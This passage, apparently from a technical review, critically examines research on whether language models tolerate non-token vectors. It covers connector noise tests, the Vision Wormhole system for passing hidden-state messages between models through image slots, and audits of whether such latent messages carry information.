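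ALIGN's blends are probably quite unlike those that *Soft Thinking* feeds to reasoning models. The outer LayerNorm gives the scores of all 128,256 tokens a standard deviation of 1, before learned multipliers. If the scores follow a bell curve, a token would need a score about 12 standard deviations above the mean to get half the total weight. The multipliers can make the weights less even, but when Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over the patches of 100 document images, the highest for any token was only 0.0118. This average can hide higher weights in individual patches. Equal blends of only five tokens made an unmodified QwQ-32B fail, so ALIGN's success probably depends on training the language model on its blends, not just on keeping them within the hull.

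The other connectors and the connectors for frozen models also reached useful scores, even though their vectors can leave the hull. ALIGN's success therefore shows that vectors built from token embeddings can be easier to learn from, but not that a language model requires them.

### Adding noise to image vectors

Masry and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each number in the encoder's output. The average score fell from 53.1% to 27.5% with the multi-layer network, but only from 58.8% to 57.1% with ALIGN.

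The noise was larger than the signal. Li and colleagues found that the outputs of a SigLIP encoder of this type have 1,152 entries and an average length of 72. The noise has a length of about 3 × √1152, or 102. Adding it would turn a typical vector by about 55 degrees.

ALIGN may lose so little because it removes most of the noise. Random noise spreads evenly over all 1,152 directions. If W₁ responded to, hypothetically, only 50 of them, the remaining noise would have a length of about 21. Masry and colleagues attribute the small loss to the hull, but the hull only limits where the result can land and can't restore the right blend once noise has changed the scores.

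The fall with the multi-layer network is more relevant to the main claim, because that system's language model had also trained on images. This training did not prevent the fall once the connector began to produce abnormal vectors. ALIGN's result suggests that the noisy features still contained enough information to answer most of the questions, although the two systems trained their encoders separately. But the multi-layer network might have destroyed that information before it reached the language model. A score with no image would show whether the noisy vectors caused wrong answers or merely lacked useful information.

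Connectors can lose information even without noise. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the nearest neighbours of image vectors before and after the connector and found that 40% to 60% of them changed. Models tended to answer wrongly when the relevant patches had lost the most information. Some failures that seem to come from a brittle language model may therefore begin in the connector.

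### Changing the order or the picture

Language models trained on images tolerate some changes to the sequence of image vectors very well. Qi and colleagues randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image vectors without retraining the model.

| Test | Normal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA (questions that need reasoning) | 61.4% | 58.6% |
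| CV-Bench 2D (spatial questions) | 56.6% | 56.3% |

Each vector was familiar and only its position was wrong, so the model was tolerating an error in context. The drops may be small partly because the tests are easy. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all 576 image vectors averaged into one, performance fell by at most 8.5% on the three tests they reported, which suggests that many of the questions need little spatial detail.

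Changing the picture itself can have larger effects. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered pictures without changing their meaning and recorded how often Qwen3-VL-2B changed its multiple-choice answer. Shifting the picture changed 6% of answers and rotating it changed 12%. Overlaid text that named an answer changed 19%, compared with 6% for random text and 4% for empty boxes, so the model was partly following the written message. For 38% of pictures, at least one alteration changed the answer.

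Shifting the picture turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, as would happen if the model had assigned similar probabilities to both answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. In all these tests, the altered picture still passed through the encoder and connector, so the language model's answers were not fully stable even for the kind of vectors it had trained on.

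### Before and after image training

Li and colleagues compared the embedding tables of two Qwen language models with those of their vision-language versions. The average row length fell from 0.69 in Qwen2 to 0.68 in Qwen2-VL, and rose from 0.80 in Qwen2.5 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL. The biggest change was in the rows for the two markers that open and close an image. In Qwen2-VL, these rows have lengths of 2.46 and 2.33, while no row in Qwen2's table is longer than 1.03.

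Li and colleagues interpret the longer rows as an attempt to compensate for long image vectors. The long markers fit this interpretation, but the average row length in Qwen2-VL does not, and other parts of the later training could have lengthened Qwen2.5-VL's rows. The markers strongly signal to the language model that image vectors follow. The layers apply the same weights at every position, so they can process an image slot differently only because of its contents and surroundings. A vector without the markers, or one shortened to the length of a text embedding, lacks cues that were present throughout image training. In Qwen2.5-VL, a vector scaled to the average length of a text embedding would be 1/66 as long as a typical image vector.

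The results are consistent with models trained on images tolerating only a narrow range of non-token vectors. These models cope well with their connector's vectors, even when the vectors are in the wrong order or many are missing, but they can do much worse when the connector's output is abnormal, as in the noise test. Image training also didn't keep the Gemma and Qwen team from collapsing on hidden states, though that test placed the states in text positions and may have had faulty code.

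These experiments don't measure how much of the tolerance comes from image training, because frozen text-only models can already use a connector's vectors. A direct test would give one language model the same vectors in the same positions before and after image training. The vectors could include connector outputs for new pictures, the same outputs with increasing amounts of noise, and hidden states from another model. If image training produces general tolerance, the image-trained version should do better with all of them. If the model learns to handle only vectors like its connector's outputs, the advantage should shrink as the noise grows and disappear for the hidden states.

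## Other models' messages in the image slots: the Vision Wormhole

Liu and colleagues put hidden states into text positions in the test where the Gemma and Qwen team's performance collapsed. Their own system is based on the idea that another model's vectors should go into the image slots. The off-manifold claim comes from the first version of their paper.

### The claim and its revision

In that version, which appeared in February 2026, Liu and colleagues used the off-manifold problem to explain why models from different families can't easily exchange continuous vectors. Liu's survey *Beyond Tokens* calls this exchange latent communication. They argued that a vector mapped from another model tends to destabilise a text-only receiver, but that a vision-language model should be able to take it in through its image slots, because multimodal training already filled those slots with continuous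 vectors. Before the revision, they also wrote that LatentMAS and a similar method gave "degenerate and unstable generations" in their mixed teams, but they published no numbers to support this.

The revised version no longer uses the term "off-manifold". It describes the difficulty as one of compatibility, since a hidden state gets its meaning from the model that computed it and a message therefore has to be adapted to its receiver. It cites the tokenizer-transfer papers only as work on models with different vocabularies, not as evidence that text-only models are brittle. It now argues for using the image slots because multimodal training has taught the language model to read continuous features there. This claim is weaker, and it would hold even if text-only models handled unfamiliar vectors well.

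### From the sender's hidden states to the receiver's image slots

The Vision Wormhole uses the same four roles as LatentMAS: the planner, critic and refiner send messages, and a final agent writes the answer in text. All the language models stay frozen. The trained parts are an encoder and a decoder for each model, together called its codec. A message travels in five steps:

1. The sender reads its prompt and any earlier messages, then runs on its own norm-matched hidden states.
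2. The encoder compresses these vectors into a message of fixed size. It has 1,026 learned queries, which gather information from the hidden states through six layers of attention, and the result is 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each. One of them, the "style" vector, also receives the mean, spread and average length of the hidden states.
3. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant) converts the message from the sender's coordinates to those of a reference model. Another converts it to the receiver's coordinates.
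4. The receiver's decoder turns the message into 256 vectors of the right width and stretches or shrinks this list to fit the number of image slots. It also computes a gate g, a single number between 0 and 1.
5. The system adds the result to the vectors that the receiver's own image encoder and connector produce for a fixed dummy image.

The vectors in the image slots are therefore

X̄ + g × Δ

where X̄ stands for the dummy image's vectors and Δ for the decoder's output. When several messages have accumulated, the decoder attends to all of them together, so the number of image slots stays the same.

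The maps are necessary because each codec trains separately and develops its own coordinates. Liu and colleagues fit the maps by running 300 texts through every model's encoder and using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. A pool of N models needs N codecs and 2(N − 1) maps, so ten models need ten codecs and 18 maps. Using a separate translator for every ordered pair would require 90 translators.

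### What the codec learns to do

Each codec learns from short texts on commonsense, programming and mathematics. The frozen model first processes a prompt that contains the text in ordinary tokens. It then processes a version in which the codec's message, in the image slots, replaces the text. Training adjusts the codec to minimise

‖h_msg − h_text‖² + 0.25 × KL(p_text ‖ p_msg) + 0.1 × (RMS(gΔ) − RMS(X̄))²

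Here h is the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, and p is the prediction for the next token. RMS, the root mean square of a vector's entries, measures the vector's typical size. Training takes only 400 steps, with two texts per step.

Three parts of the design limit how far the message moves from ordinary image vectors. The message starts from the dummy image's vectors, the gate can weaken what is added to them, and the RMS term pulls the size of the addition towards the size of those vectors. None of the three controls the addition's direction. If the addition is as long as the dummy vector and at right angles to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long as the dummy vector and points 45 degrees away from it. The message is therefore about the right length, but nothing keeps it inside the thin region of vectors that the model's connector can produce.

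The other two terms of the loss measure only how the receiver responds, as in prompt tuning, and Liu and colleagues describe the codec's output as a continuous prompt. Because it writes a new soft prompt for every message, the codec is much like *xRAG*'s adapter, which worked with a frozen text-only Mistral. The codec's success in the image slots therefore needn't depend on the receiver's training on images.

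The gate also protects the receiver from meaningless messages. In one test, Qwen's decoder gave an average gate of 0.655 to messages made from 20 image captions and 0.0185 to 200 messages of random numbers. A random message thus enters at about 2% of full strength, leaving the language model with little more than a dummy image. This robustness comes from the codec, and it says nothing about how the language model would respond to a random message at full strength. (The random numbers all had the same spread, so the gate may respond to scale rather than to meaning.)

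### Accuracy and speed compared with text

Liu and colleagues compared the Vision Wormhole with exchanging text between the same models in the same roles. They formed six teams from four small vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking, Gemma-3-4B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B) and ran each team on nine tests, for 54 pairs of team and test. On average, the teams were 6.0 points more accurate with the Vision Wormhole than with text and ran 1.69 times as fast.

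Accuracy rose in 42 of the 54 pairs, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. The largest gain was 26.2 points on HumanEval-Plus, for SmolVLM2 and Gemma. The largest loss was 10 points on AIME 2024, for LFM and Qwen, though that is only three problems out of 30. Each result comes from one random seed.

The Vision Wormhole was slower than text in seven pairs, six of them on programming tests, probably because it uses a fixed number of hidden-state steps. On AIME, where agents could write up to 20,000 tokens per message, replacing text saved a lot of time, and SmolVLM2 and Qwen ran 5.5 times as fast. On HumanEval-Plus, LFM and Gemma took 11.3 seconds per problem with text and 19.8 seconds with the Vision Wormhole.

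The next table shows each team's average published score over the nine tests, and the average that the model that writes its final answer scored alone. In the two-model teams, this model is also the critic, and the other model is the planner and refiner.

| Other model → final model | Final model alone | Team with text | Team with Vision Wormhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 → Gemma | 55.7 | 41.6 | 53.0 |
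| LFM → Gemma | 55.7 | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 50.8 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| LFM → Qwen | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| SmolVLM2 → Qwen | 50.8 | 45.2 | 52.1 |
| SmolVLM2, LFM, Gemma → Qwen | 50.8 | 43.4 | 51.8 |

About 95% of the total gain over text comes from the four teams in which the final model scored well below its solo score when given text messages. SmolVLM2 averaged only 25.8% alone, so its written plans may often have led a stronger model to wrong answers. With the Vision Wormhole, every team scored within four points of its final model working alone, and both teams that ended with Gemma scored below Gemma alone.

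The choice of sender also made little difference. With Qwen as the final model, the Vision Wormhole's GSM8K accuracy was between 74.8% and 76.6% for all four sets of senders, but it ranged from 62.8% to 80.8% when the senders communicated in text. With Gemma as the final model, the Vision Wormhole's accuracy was 85.1% with LFM as the sender and 85.4% with SmolVLM2. A codec trained on only 90 texts beat text communication by an average of 3.8 points in two teams, compared with 4.3 points for the full codec.

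The simplest explanation is that the final model made little use of the Vision Wormhole's messages, and that much of their advantage over text came from doing no harm. Liu and colleagues also told the agents to keep their text messages brief, but this did not have the same effect. Pooled accuracy on 128 GSM8K questions per team was 66.3% with brief text, 68.8% with normal text and 77.0% with the Vision Wormhole.

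The Vision Wormhole also tests sending the text as a picture, which the receiver reads through its own image encoder and connector. The image slots then hold the kind of vector the receiver was trained on. Gemma and Qwen averaged 39.1% this way, against 52.7% with ordinary text, and SmolVLM2 and Qwen averaged 34.2% against 45.2%. In these tests, familiar vectors weren't enough to make a message as useful as ordinary text, though the reason may be that small models read dense text in pictures badly. In a different arrangement, with Qwen3-VL-8B writing the final answer, pictures of text scored 92.2% on 128 GSM8K questions and ordinary text scored 90.6%.

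With Gemma and Qwen, the Vision Wormhole scored 77.0% on GSM8K and 37.2% on HumanEval-Plus, on the questions where LatentMAS-Hybrid scored zero. That was well above CIPHER's blends but a few points below full-length text. The Vision Wormhole differs from blends and hidden states in two ways, its trained codec and its use of image slots, so we can't tell from these scores which one explains the improvement.

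### Image slots against a text prefix

The experiment that comes closest to separating them uses one Qwen vision-language model and two codecs. One codec adds its output to a dummy image's vectors in 64 image slots, and the other adds its output to the embeddings of space tokens at 64 text positions in the input. Liu and colleagues gave both codecs the same architecture, the same starting weights where possible, and the same number of training steps on the same texts in the same order. Both codecs then received the same hidden states from the intermediate agents, and the model answered 256 questions from each test. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

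| Test | Image slots | Text prefix | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8% (194) | 60.2% (154) | 15.6 points | 4.1 points |
| MedQA | 34.4% (88) | 27.0% (69) | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |

If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/256 + p₂(1 − p₂)/256)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The GSM8K difference is 3.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. The MedQA difference is 1.8, so it could plausibly be noise. Both codecs faced the same questions, and a paired analysis might give a sharper answer, but it would require the results for each question. Neither calculation covers the luck of training, because each codec was trained only once.

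The MedQA scores are also hard to interpret because they are low. Guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. The text prefix did no better than that, and the image slots scored about three standard errors above it. In the main experiments, teams using the Vision Wormhole with Qwen3-VL-2B as the final model scored 47% to 50% on MedQA. Something about the ablation, perhaps the compression into 64 positions, apparently lowered MedQA scores in both conditions.

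The ablation doesn't include a GSM8K run in which Qwen receives no message. If Qwen would have scored about 60% without one, the image message helped and the text prefix was useless, but if it would have scored about 75%, the image message made no difference and the text prefix did harm. The main results favour the second explanation, since accuracy stayed near 75% whichever model sent the messages. In that case, the ablation measures how much a learned message disturbs the model in each position, and provides little evidence about communication.

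The image slots' advantage has several possible causes. Image training may have taught the model to accept a wide range of vectors there, as Liu and colleagues propose. But the arms differ in the tokens around the message, in how attention processes it, and probably in scale. The RMS term pulls each codec's output towards the size of its starting vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, a typical image vector is 66 times as long as a token embedding. If this Qwen model is similar, the text codec had to produce far shorter vectors with the same learning rate. Li and colleagues found that such a difference in scale can badly slow a connector's training.

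Four hundred steps is also very few for learning a text prefix; Lester and colleagues trained theirs for 30,000. The text codec may therefore have been undertrained, and the gap might shrink with longer training. A learning curve for each arm would show whether it does.

The experiment's two arms compare two places in one vision-language model that has already trained on images. A better score in the image slots fits the idea that image training creates tolerance mainly where the image vectors go. But the experiment doesn't test how a text-only model would respond to either message, so it can't show that text-only models lack tolerance.

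Qwen's output also didn't collapse into gibberish with the text prefix. With 64 unfamiliar vectors at text positions, Qwen solved 154 of 256 GSM8K problems, while LatentMAS-Hybrid scored zero. This is consistent with the results for optimised vectors in text-only models. The off-manifold claim could still be right if image training made Qwen's text positions more tolerant of unfamiliar vectors too. Training the same text codec for a text-only Qwen model of similar size would test this.

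### Whether the messages carry information

Liu and colleagues also ran a memory test in which Qwen reads 17 GSM8K questions with their answers and sends a message to Gemma. Gemma then receives one of the questions and picks its answer from a shuffled list of all 17. Over 300 queries, it was right 36.0% of the time with the Vision Wormhole and 34.0% with a text message. Random guessing would score about 6%, but Gemma can solve many of these problems itself, so some of its correct choices may not depend on the message. In a version where Gemma both sent and received and the memory held only the target, text scored 100% and the Vision Wormhole 88.9%. With larger memories, the Vision Wormhole did better than text.

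Translating messages between models loses some detail. The affine map raised the similarity between messages that two models produced for the same input from 0.26 to 0.84, but the matching message ranked first among 1,000 candidates only 10% of the time. Chance would give 0.1%, so the maps preserve some information specific to each message, but usually not enough to identify it.

Two audits from 2026 examined whether receivers use a message's content. Both studied text-only models that pass KV caches to each other, not the Vision Wormhole. Their main test swaps in a well-formed message that the sender produced for a different question. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the right message wasn't needed.

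*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) applied this to LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It split the total effect of a message into the effect of receiving another question's message and the extra effect of receiving the right one. The table gives accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model and test | Total effect | Another question's message | Extra from the right message |
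|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On MATH-500, more than half of each gain remained when the message came from a different problem. The samples are small, with 40 to 100 questions per model and test, and several of the intervals include zero. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a message for itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the 4B model, the sender's message did no better than the receiver's own, so the extra 5.17 points didn't require a second agent.

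*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) used much larger samples and added a task that the receiver can't solve alone. The sender's input is four made-up facts, each pairing two nonsense words. The receiver gets one word from a pair and has to produce the other. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from irrelevant facts of the same form, it scored 23% to 25%, about the level of guessing. With another question's cache, about 64% of its answers matched that question's facts, so the receiver was clearly using the cache's contents.

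On ordinary benchmarks, the cache's content hardly mattered. Cheng and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and the 8B model on MedQA. Scores with the right cache and with a mismatched one differed by no more than 2.8 points, which is the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had claimed for LatentMAS. This conflicts with the 5.17-point difference in the smaller audit. The larger study deserves more weight because it used 500 questions and five seeds per comparison, though its GSM8K questions came from the public training set, which the models may have partly memorised.

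Cheng and colleagues also filled the cache with zeros and with random numbers that had the right mean and spread. On MedQA, zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. Random numbers made accuracy collapse. This shows that text-only models can fail badly on arbitrary vectors, even when the vectors have the right overall scale. The result supports part of the off-manifold claim, but the random numbers replaced keys and values at every layer, which is a much larger change than adding a few strange vectors at the input.

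The Vision Wormhole's nine benchmarks are also ordinary ones that the final model can often solve alone. LatentMAS's results on such benchmarks seemed to show communication too, but swapping the messages cast doubt on that interpretation.

Only *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) examined messages from the Vision Wormhole itself. Wu and Zhu trained a sparse autoencoder on messages exchanged by Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B. This network rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Using four features per vector reduced a message from 2,052 to 16 kilobytes, and the rebuilt messages had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the originals. Average accuracy over seven tests was 49.85% with the original messages and 49.77% with the rebuilt ones.

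Much of this compression may not depend on the autoencoder. According to Wu and Zhu, the codec concentrates its meaningful structure in 18 of the 1,026 positions. Sending only those, at half the numerical precision, would take 18 kilobytes, although nobody has tested whether a receiver could rebuild the rest. The autoencoder also used only 50 of its 4,096 features, and nearly the same ones in every test. That could mean the messages draw on a small shared code, but Wu and Zhu point out that a failure in the autoencoder's training could produce the same result.

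The steady accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used the messages. The rebuilt messages were almost identical to the originals, so accuracy would have stayed about the same whether the receiver relied on them completely or ignored them. Wu and Zhu also zeroed the features of the style vector and swapped parts between messages. A hybrid that was almost identical to one source message had a similarity of only 0.54 with the other, so the two original messages were quite different. Wu and Zhu didn't run the receiver on these altered messages.
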